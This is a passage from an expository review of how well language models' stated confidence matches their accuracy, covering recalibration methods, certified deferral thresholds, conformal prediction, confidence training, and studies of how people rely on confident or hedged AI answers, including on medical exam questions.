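Temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence from above 50% to below it. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered only 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so scaling could not bring its expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.276, and the measured value was 0.283. For Llama 3.2 1B, the bound was 0.252 and the measured value was 0.254. In eight of the 22 combinations, the search for the best temperature reached 100, the highest value Shen allowed. Shen writes that all eight ended within one percentage point of the bound, but the accuracies in the paper imply that only five did. The other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it.

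Platt scaling avoids the problem because a negative b can move a confidence below 50%.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE: uncorrected | ECE: temperature | ECE: Platt | ECE: isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
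| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B on science questions, which was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling in six combinations, so it works poorly mainly for models with low accuracy.

After Platt scaling, Qwen2.5 0.5B's stated confidence would be near 22% for most TruthfulQA answers. Confidence that low gives a user reason not to rely on any of them, but it does not help her find the correct ones, since the model's AUROC is still 0.477.

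A developer cannot simply reuse a temperature fitted for another model or question set. The best temperature for Gemma 3 4B was 3.24 on science questions and 57.8 on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 combinations of model and question set where temperature scaling could work, Shen found a mean ECE of 0.157 with a single shared temperature, 0.155 with one temperature per question set, and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each combination.

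### Setting a threshold with a certified error limit

Coverage is the share of questions a model still answers itself when it defers those below a confidence threshold. An operator wants the highest coverage that keeps the error rate among those answers under some limit, such as 10%.

She could find a threshold that meets the limit on her labeled questions, but it might do so by luck. Suppose 50 answers pass the threshold and all are right. The true error rate is probably not zero. If it were r, the chance of 50 right answers in a row would be (1 − r)^50. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

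r = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

The operator can therefore certify with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5.8%. The 95% is the reliability of her test and is separate from the confidence the model states.

The calculation assumes that she chose the threshold in advance. If she tried 20 thresholds and picked one that looked good, she had 20 chances to be lucky. Shen allows for this by dividing the 5% by the number of thresholds, which gives 0.25%:

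r = 1 − 0.0025^(1/50) = 11.3%

The same 50 perfect answers now fail to certify a 10% limit. It would take 57.

When some answers are wrong, the certified limit is the highest error rate that would still give at least that probability of so few errors. This is called the Clopper-Pearson bound. Shen used 200 labeled questions for each question set, and the models stated about 20 different confidence values on average, each of which is a possible threshold. If all 200 answers pass the threshold, certifying a 10% limit allows at most 8 errors (4%), and certifying a 20% limit allows at most 24 (12%).

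At a 20% limit, Shen's procedure certified three of the 22 combinations of model and question set. At 10% it certified none.

| Certified at a 20% limit | Coverage | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The first two models deferred almost no questions. They passed because they were accurate on science questions, not because their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Deferral made a large difference only on TruthfulQA, where deferring more than half of the questions cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%. One of the deferred questions was about domestic violence law. The model had answered it incorrectly with a stated confidence of 90%, which the correction lowered to 69.6%, just under the threshold of 70.2%.

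A model that fails certification may still be within the error limit. Gemma 3 12B was wrong on 10.8% of the science test questions but failed certification at the 20% limit, probably because it made a few more errors on the 200 questions used for certification. Using more labeled questions would make such failures less likely.

The certificate also covers only the model's own answers. Whether deferring the other questions improves the final result depends on who answers them. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested deferral from a small model to Gemma 4 31B in a preregistered analysis. On the 1,218 test prompts, the small model was right more often (92.7%) than the larger one (87.5%), and the paper claims no gain over using the small model alone.

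### Using a threshold on different questions

A certificate is only guaranteed to hold if future questions resemble the labeled ones. To test what happens when they don't, Shen chose thresholds for a 20% error limit on science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA. The corrected columns use a separate temperature for each question set.

| Model | Uncorrected: coverage | Uncorrected: error rate | Corrected: coverage | Corrected: error rate |
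|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | No answers |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

Every model exceeded the 20% error limit on TruthfulQA before correction. Three of the five had stayed under that limit on science questions without deferring any, so their thresholds let almost every answer through, and the models' confidence did not fall when the questions became harder. Correcting the stated confidence for TruthfulQA nearly solved the problem for Gemma 3 12B but did not help Llama 3.1 8B, whose AUROC of 0.52 means its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. An operator who had set the threshold on science questions would have sent out Llama answers that were wrong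 half the time.

A better confidence signal and more labeled questions allow stricter error limits. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities and about 586 labeled science questions to set a threshold for a 10% error limit. Qwen3-4B could then answer 85% of the questions with a mean error rate of 7.0%, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% with 6.7%, and Gemma 3 4B answered 29% with 5.4%. Shen certified nothing at this limit, but the two studies used different models, confidence signals and sample sizes, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

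Salem and colleagues' guarantee was also weaker than it should have been. The error rate should have exceeded 10% in at most 5% of their 500 random data splits, but it did so in 9% to 11%. They blame the small number of labeled questions. Another cause may be that they chose among 100 thresholds without dividing the 5% among them, as Shen does.

When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, the standard method exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. The proposed remedy is to certify separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. With this change, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded the limit in the main test, but they answered only about 48% of the questions, and Gemma 3 4B answered 8%.

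### Training a model to state better confidence

Retraining can change which answers get high confidence, which recalibration cannot do. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered experiment. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli counted the right answers to each question and converted the count into a target confidence, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence.

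Cacioli calls the count of right answers "self-consistency", a term that usually means agreement among repeated answers. The count had an AUROC of 0.999, but an app could not get that result by asking the model ten times, because it would have no answer key.

The preregistered plan used only questions for which the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This filter removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The model learned to state 95% confidence whatever the question. On 1,000 new questions, it stated near-maximum confidence on 98.4%, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. Cacioli's preregistered decision rules required stopping after this result.

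Cacioli then put the 893 questions back and trained the model again with the same settings. AUROC on the new questions rose to 0.774. The model now stated 95% confidence on 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% on 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right. It almost never stated a confidence in between. High-confidence errors fell from at least 405 to about 114, a large improvement for anyone who acts on confident answers. However, nearly one in four high-confidence answers was still wrong, and overall accuracy was 7.5 points lower than before training.

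A control experiment supports the result. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so training on the format alone did not help. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Measured accuracy there rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but some of that gain may come from a change in how the model wrote its answers. Comparison with the model trained on shuffled targets can't show how much, because only 66 of that model's 498 replies were readable.

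The repair is weaker evidence than the preregistered failure because Cacioli designed it after seeing the failure. A researcher who can change the method after each disappointing result will eventually find a version that works, sometimes by chance, just as an operator who tries 20 thresholds may find one that only looks safe. Cacioli's change had a clear rationale and a large effect, but the result comes from one model and one training run, so it should be tested in a new experiment with the method fixed in advance.

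Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about low-confidence examples by another route. Their reward for an answer is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the answer's squared error in the Brier score:

Reward = y − (c − y)²

A model trained this way learns only from the confidence values it tries. Wang and colleagues prove that the training pressure toward a value is proportional to how often the model already states it. A model that almost never says 30% therefore gets almost no training toward 30%, even on questions where 30% would be the best value to state.

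Their remedy is a preparatory round of training on examples with a wide range of confidence levels. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the success rate on the question and the answer's own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 40% of the answers were right, each right one got a target of 70% and each wrong one 20%. They then balanced the examples so that every target value was equally common, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in right answers.

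| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Preparation, then reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. The reward alone raised AUROC on these tests, although AUROC had not risen during training. All the training questions were mathematical, and the improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where the model's ECE was still 0.18. For Gemma 4 E2B, mean ECE on six question sets was 0.234 with the reward alone and 0.125 with the preparation.

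*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that poorly designed confidence rewards can reduce accuracy, mostly on harder questions.

Developers who can read a model's token probabilities can train those instead of its stated confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* reports fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on correct answers, many of them generated by the model itself. Averaged over seven question sets, the ECE of its token probabilities fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and their AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. The training covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the result may not hold on other tasks.

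Retraining also made confidence thresholds more useful. In one experiment, the model looked up background text whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Before retraining, moving the threshold from 10% to 90% only raised the share of questions it looked up from 25% to 31%, because most confidence values were close to 0 or 100%. After retraining, the share ranged from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 70%, the retrained model looked up text for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got by looking up text for all of them.

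### Conformal prediction on medical questions

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence score. The set contains the right answer with a probability the developer chooses, such as 90%, if new questions resemble the labeled questions used for calibration.

The method needs a probability for every option. For each labeled question, the developer subtracts the probability of the right option from 1 to get a score, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability. She then finds the value that about 90% of the scores are at or below. With 99 questions, this is the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. In the multiple-choice version of the nurse's question, the model gave 0.58 to "give the dose" and 0.40 to "withhold it". The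 set would include both, and the nurse would see that neither was ruled out.

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested this on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. The models were Qwen2.5 7B and Jais 7B, a model adapted for Arabic. In all 24 settings, the share of sets containing the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target. But the sets were often too large to be useful, as these results for a 90% target show.

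| Model and language | Accuracy | Mean share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

A set chosen at random would reach the 90% target by including 90% of the options, so the Arabic sets from Jais were hardly better than random. Because the English and Arabic questions came from different exams, the results do not show how language affects the models.

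The 90% guarantee is an average over all questions. When Qwen's set contained a single option, which a user would naturally read as a confident answer, that option was right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic. The rate can also fall below 90% in particular subjects, as it did for Arabic surgery questions, where Qwen's sets contained the right answer only 78% of the time.

Mariya also used temperature scaling, and it worked even though three of the four accuracies were below 50%. ECE fell from between 0.24 and 0.49 to between 0.035 and 0.068. This does not contradict Shen's proof, because Mariya scaled the scores s of all the options together:

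p(k) = e^(s(k)/T) / Σ e^(s(j)/T)

As the temperature T rises, the options approach equal probability, which is 25% each when there are four. Confidence in the top option can therefore fall below 50%, which is impossible when the correction uses only a single stated confidence above 50%.

Deferral worked well only for Qwen in English. When Qwen answered just the fifth of English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. In Arabic, the rate fell from 57.0% to 35.4%. Jais was still wrong on 44.8% of its most confident fifth in English and 54.3% in Arabic, although its expected calibration error after scaling was only 0.042 in both languages.

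### What each method requires

An app could also ask the model the same question several times, in the same or different words, and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that they are right. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tests both versions on small models, including Gemma 3 4B. This method needs no answer key, but it multiplies the computation and can miss errors that the model repeats. In Cacioli's experiment, Gemma 3 4B got all ten answers wrong on 729 of 2,000 questions. An app could detect those errors by this method only where the wrong answers differed from one another.

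| Method | Labeled questions | Token probabilities | Repeated answers in use | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Platt or isotonic correction of stated confidence | 200 per model and question set in the tests above | No | No | No |
| Certified threshold on stated confidence | 200, too few for a 10% limit | No | No | No |
| Certified threshold on token probability | About 586 | Yes | No | No |
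| Conformal prediction | About 700 to 1,200, plus as many to fit the temperature | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement among repeated answers | None to rank answers, some to turn agreement into a percentage | No | Yes | No |
| Training of stated confidence | 2,000 for Gemma 3 4B | No | No | Yes |

Someone using a chat app can at most repeat her question. A developer who sees only a closed model's text can recalibrate its stated confidence, certify a threshold for deferring, or check whether repeated answers agree. With an open model, a developer can use every method in the table, although an offline phone may be too slow to generate repeated answers.

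Labeled questions are likely to be the hardest requirement for specialist apps to meet. School science questions come with an answer key, but for the midwives' assistant an expert would have to write or check the answers to several hundred questions like those midwives ask. The developer would need to rerun these questions after each model update, because a correction fitted to one model may not suit the next.

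## How people act on confident wrong advice

When a small model states 95% confidence in an answer, the user has to decide whether to act on it or check it first. If that confidence is too high, the harm depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much attention people pay to the model's stated confidence.

### When an answer is worth checking

Suppose checking an answer costs c, in time or money, and acting on a wrong answer costs L. If the answer has a probability p of being right, acting without checking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Checking always costs c, and the simplest assumption is that it catches every error. A person should then act unchecked only when (1 − p) × L is less than c, which is the same as:

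p > 1 − c/L

Suppose a person loses c = 1 by checking advice and L = 10 by acting on wrong advice. She then expects to lose less by acting than by checking if she is more than 90% confident that the advice is right. If she believes a stated confidence of 95%, she expects to lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 by acting and 1 by checking, so she acts without checking.

Whether she is right to do so depends on the model's true accuracy. In the earlier example, the small model was right on 65% of the answers it gave with 95% stated confidence, and the large one on 93%. Acting on the small model's answers loses 3.5 on average, so she should have checked, while acting on the large model's answers loses 0.7, so she was right to act. If the loss from a mistake is only 2, the average losses fall to 0.7 and 0.14, and acting is right in both cases.

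| Cost of a mistake (checking costs 1) | Threshold | Best choice at 65% accuracy | Best choice at 93% accuracy | Choice of someone who believes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Act | Act | Act |
| 10 | 90% | Check | Act | Act |
| 16 | 93.75% | Check | Check | Act |
| 30 | 96.7% | Check | Check | Check |

Overconfidence does harm when a model's stated confidence is high enough to justify acting without checking but its true accuracy is not. Higher stakes make this more likely because they raise the accuracy needed to skip the check. If a check counts as a loss of 1, the harm begins once a mistake counts as a loss of about 2.9 for the small model and about 14 for the large one, where it is slight. When a mistake counts as 16, acting on the small model's answers without checking loses 4.6 more on average than checking them, and acting on the large model's loses 0.12 more.

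A person who believes the 95% should still check the answer if a mistake would be at least 20 times as bad as the trouble of checking. This probably applies to the nurse even if the 95% is accurate, since a wrong dose could kill her patient and she can look up the breathing rate in a printed guideline in a minute or two. If the model stated 99% instead, the threshold would rise to 100 times, so overconfidence could lead people to skip a needed check in more cases.

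How much people rely on a model depends on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake, according to the research review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A person who knows the subject may spot an error and come to no harm, while a beginner has little to judge by except how confident the model seems.

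### Confident wording as a signal

Most experiments on how people respond to a language model's confidence express that confidence in words instead of percentages. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the phrase that introduced an answer greatly affected how often people relied on the answer.

| Phrase | Share of cases in which people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
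| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 responses. Small differences therefore mean little, and "I am sure it's" scored 84% although it means the same as "I'm sure it's". The difference between 4% and 96% is too large to be due to chance.

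People would be right to rely on strong wording if strongly worded answers were more often correct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether they were, using Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. The models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in each of five languages, prompted to include an expression of certainty or doubt. Raters sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on these ratings did the same for the Llama models.

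Averaged over the five languages, about 49% of Llama 8B's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for Llama 70B and 15% for GPT-4o. Most of the difference between the two Llama models came from languages other than English. In English, the error rates were 38% for Llama 8B and 36% for Llama 70B, while in German they were 77% and 66%. Llama 8B answered only 23% of all German questions correctly, which is below chance, so the German result may partly reflect a problem with the test.

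Rathi and colleagues measured reliance by recruiting 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese) and testing them in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's…". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves, which is the same choice as in the formula. They relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time on average, and 66% of the time in English. The last column below is the English figure multiplied by each model's error rate.

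| Model (English) | Accuracy: all answers | Accuracy: strongly worded answers | Strongly worded answers that are wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 62% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 64% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 89% | 7% |

Strong wording was almost useless for telling the Llama models' right answers from their wrong ones, but for GPT-4o it was a modest sign of a better answer.

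If a check counts as a loss of 1 and a mistake as a loss of 10, people who rely on 66% of the strongly worded answers and check the rest would lose about 2.9 per answer with Llama 8B and 1.1 with GPT-4o, compared with 1 if they checked every answer. With Llama 8B, trusting strong wording this much is therefore much worse than checking everything. With GPT-4o it is only slightly worse, because the accuracy of its strongly worded answers is just below 90%, the level at which relying on an answer is as good as checking it.

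The last column is a calculation, and nobody observed people accepting these errors. Participants never saw an answer, so they could not notice that one was wrong. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is most plausible when they know nothing about the subject.

More hedging does not always make people more careful. GPT-4o hedged much more often in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. They may have taken the hedges as ordinary politeness.

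### Judging an answer by its explanation

Many replies contain neither strong wording nor a hedge, so people must judge the answer by its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities.

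GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini, a cheap closed model, answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions with a wide range of token probabilities, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The explanations conveyed little of the useful information the models had computed about which answers were doubtful.

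In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and whether the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the model's stated certainty.

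Participants responded to the wording, so the researchers simulated a model that words its answers according to their token probability. They kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the probability, such as "not sure" for a low-probability answer. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations.

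However, participants' final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Participants agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Participants learned from an honest warning that an answer was doubtful, but they did not know a better one. A warning is more useful to someone who can check the answer, such as a nurse with a printed guideline.

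People can also remain fairly confident in a wrong judgment that a model helped them reach. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims using retrieved passages or a model's explanations. Their average confidence in their wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What hedging changes

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedging in a preregistered experiment with 404 participants. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source to find or check an answer. Three groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half of the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…").

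| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Right | Used their own internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Participants who saw unhedged replies were less accurate than those without AI and took longer per question (2.1 minutes versus 1.6), but they were about as confident in their final answers (4.3 versus 4.2 on a five-point scale).

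Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge contained no information about whether a reply was right. The hedges still helped because they prompted some people to check an AI that was wrong half the time. At that accuracy, checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake is more than twice as bad as having to check. With a model that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cause unnecessary checks.

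Hedging some replies may also have made people more careful with the others. People in the first-person group were about as accurate with unhedged replies (73.6%) as with hedged ones (75.7%), and well above the 63.9% of the group that saw no hedges. But they were also less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to leave the hedges out.

The experiment also shows that real checking can miss many errors, contrary to the assumption that it catches them all. Nearly everyone in the group without AI searched the internet, and about a quarter of their answers were still wrong. With c = 1 and L = 10, a person who replaced the small model's answer with the result of such a search would lose 1 + 0.26 × 10 = 3.6 on average, slightly more than the 3.5 she would lose by acting on the model's answer. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that were hard to look up, so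 a guideline that covers the exact question should be a much better check.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to act on an answer, but even a plain reply with no stated confidence may be enough to stop them from declining. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because this model almost always got them wrong.

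In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with access to it declined 3%. The other experiments gave similar results, although in some of them the share declined without AI was below 44%. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%.

One experiment also measured participants' confidence. Without AI or money at stake, their mean confidence was 29.6% and they answered 27.6% of the questions correctly, an overconfidence gap of two points. With AI, participants' mean confidence was 75.9% and they answered 10.0% correctly, a gap of 66 points. The gap with AI is about as large as those of small models on very hard questions, although the advice included no statement of confidence.

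The low accuracy suggests that many participants copied the advice. From the second experiment on, they saw one of three recorded replies to each question. Only two of the 18 replies contained an answer the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who always copied would be right about 11% of the time. Participants with AI and no money at stake were right on 7% to 11% of the questions. Those without AI did better, so the advice must have replaced some answers people would otherwise have got right.

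In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under these rules, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The average result for all six questions can be calculated from the rates that Marcoccia and colleagues report.

| With money at stake | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI | Result: no AI | Result: AI |
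|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, one reminder of the rules | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% | −7 cents | −38 cents |
| Advice on request, reminder at every question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% | −3 cents | −36 cents |
| Automatic advice, reminder at every question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% | −4 cents | −39 cents |

Participants could have avoided any loss by declining every question. In the first of these experiments, those with AI had a mean confidence of 73.5%, so answering made sense given what they believed, but they were right only 17% of the time. Their overconfidence put their confidence above the threshold for answering, as the formula predicts. Participants without AI did not follow the formula closely, answering 79% of the questions despite a mean confidence of 38%.

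The payments made people somewhat more careful. In the first experiment, participants asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions with payments and 5.4 without, and were right on 17% with payments and 10% without. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but none of the three experiments showed that weakening.

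Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results cannot reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know this. If chatbots had usually given them correct answers before, following the advice was reasonable. The experiments show how people behave when a model is wrong, but not how often models are wrong. Three newer models the researchers tried all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

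People do not accept all advice so readily. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way toward another person's opinion. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 participants used the advice of seven artificial advisers less than they could have. People may have accepted advice about the color of a turtle in a film more readily because few remember such a detail, so they had little opinion of their own to weigh against the advice. A beginner with a technical question is in much the same position.

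### Percentages and model size

None of the experiments above showed participants a percentage that a language model had stated, and none tested whether people respond differently to small and large models. Rathi and colleagues compared only how models of different sizes worded their answers, and their participants did not know which model had produced a reply. The three models in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues differed in more than size, and one answered a different kind of question.

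Some evidence comes from studies of other AI systems. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people classified sentiment and answered questions better when they saw the system's numerical confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6). Neither result shows what people do when a system states 95% confidence on nearly every answer and is often wrong.

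Microsoft already lists "I am 60% confident that…" among the hedges that can reduce overreliance, but it cites Kim and colleagues, who tested only hedges without numbers. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users. A small model that states 95% confidence almost every time would rarely give a figure as low as 60%, so its users would seldom see a warning.

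Researchers could directly test how stated confidence affects checking by giving people a small and a large model's answers to the same questions, showing the stated confidence for some of the answers, and counting how often people check them. If both models stated 95% confidence, people could tell that the small model's answers needed more checking only by noticing errors in them.

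## High-confidence errors in medical advice

Most of the evidence on how far patients and nurses can rely on a model's stated confidence comes from medical exam questions, which have answer keys that let researchers count thousands of errors. Few researchers have examined which of those errors would harm someone, and even fewer have studied real users, who may leave out a decisive symptom.

### Nine models on licensing questions

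*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of small and large models in medicine. Nine models answered 2,522 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The prompt limited each model to an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, so the models could not reason first. Four of them have up to about 15 billion parameters: Phi-3-Mini, Phi-3-Medium, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. All nine date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are more accurate.

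For each model, the researchers chose the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This was the threshold with the largest difference between the share of right answers that scored above it and the share of wrong answers that did.

| Model | Best threshold | Right above it | Right below it | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
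| Phi-3-Mini | 98% | 58% | 55% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 66% | 52% | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 71% | 54% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 92% | 71% | 56% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% | 77% | 62% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 82% | 58% | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 61% | 44% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 84% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 95% | 79% | 0.70 | 0.87 |

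The models stated their confidence in multiples of five, so the answers above a threshold of 98% are those stated at 100%. Phi-3-Mini was right 58% of the time when it stated 100% confidence and 55% of the time when it stated less, so a user could learn almost nothing from its stated confidence. GPT-4o was right on 95% of the answers it stated at 95% or 100%, which is close to its stated confidence.

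Phi-3-Mini answered 56.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 89% correctly. Based on these figures and the shares of right and wrong answers above each confidence threshold, Phi-3-Mini gave a wrong answer with complete certainty on about 23% of all questions. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with at least 95% confidence on about 3%. Phi-3-Mini's Brier score was 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time.

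Within the open families, the larger model's confident answers were right more often, but its stated confidence was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose by 0.02 from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and fell by 0.04 from Gemma 2 9B to 27B. Shen and Michael and colleagues found similar results on non-medical questions. Two of OpenAI's models did better, and GPT-4o's stated confidence was moderately useful for warning of errors. The paper's abstract gives slightly different values for the lowest and highest AUROCs (0.52 and 0.68), but the difference does not affect these findings.

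### Token probability as a warning of error

For all nine models, the token probability of the answer letter predicted errors much better than the model's stated confidence. Phi-3-Mini's token probability (AUROC 0.71) separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as GPT-4o's stated confidence (0.70). Bentegeac and colleagues found that the models often spread their probability over several options when they were wrong and put nearly all of it on one option when they were right.

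An app could use this signal to mark doubtful answers for checking. The work this would save depends on how many correct answers it also marks. In the table, every answer below the best threshold counts as marked. The last row is calculated from the error rates and overall accuracy in the paper.

| Share marked for checking | Phi-3-Mini: stated confidence | Phi-3-Mini: token probability | GPT-4o: stated confidence | GPT-4o: token probability |
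|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 48% | 88% | 74% | 87% |
| Right answers | 45% | 56% | 34% | 21% |
| All answers | 46% | 70% | 38% | 28% |

Token probability thresholds would flag nearly nine in ten errors for either model. To catch these errors, a nurse would have to check 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 70% of Phi-3-Mini's. Of the answers she did not check, 2% would still be wrong with GPT-4o and 18% with Phi-3-Mini. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same answers they evaluated them on, so the results on new questions would probably be slightly worse.

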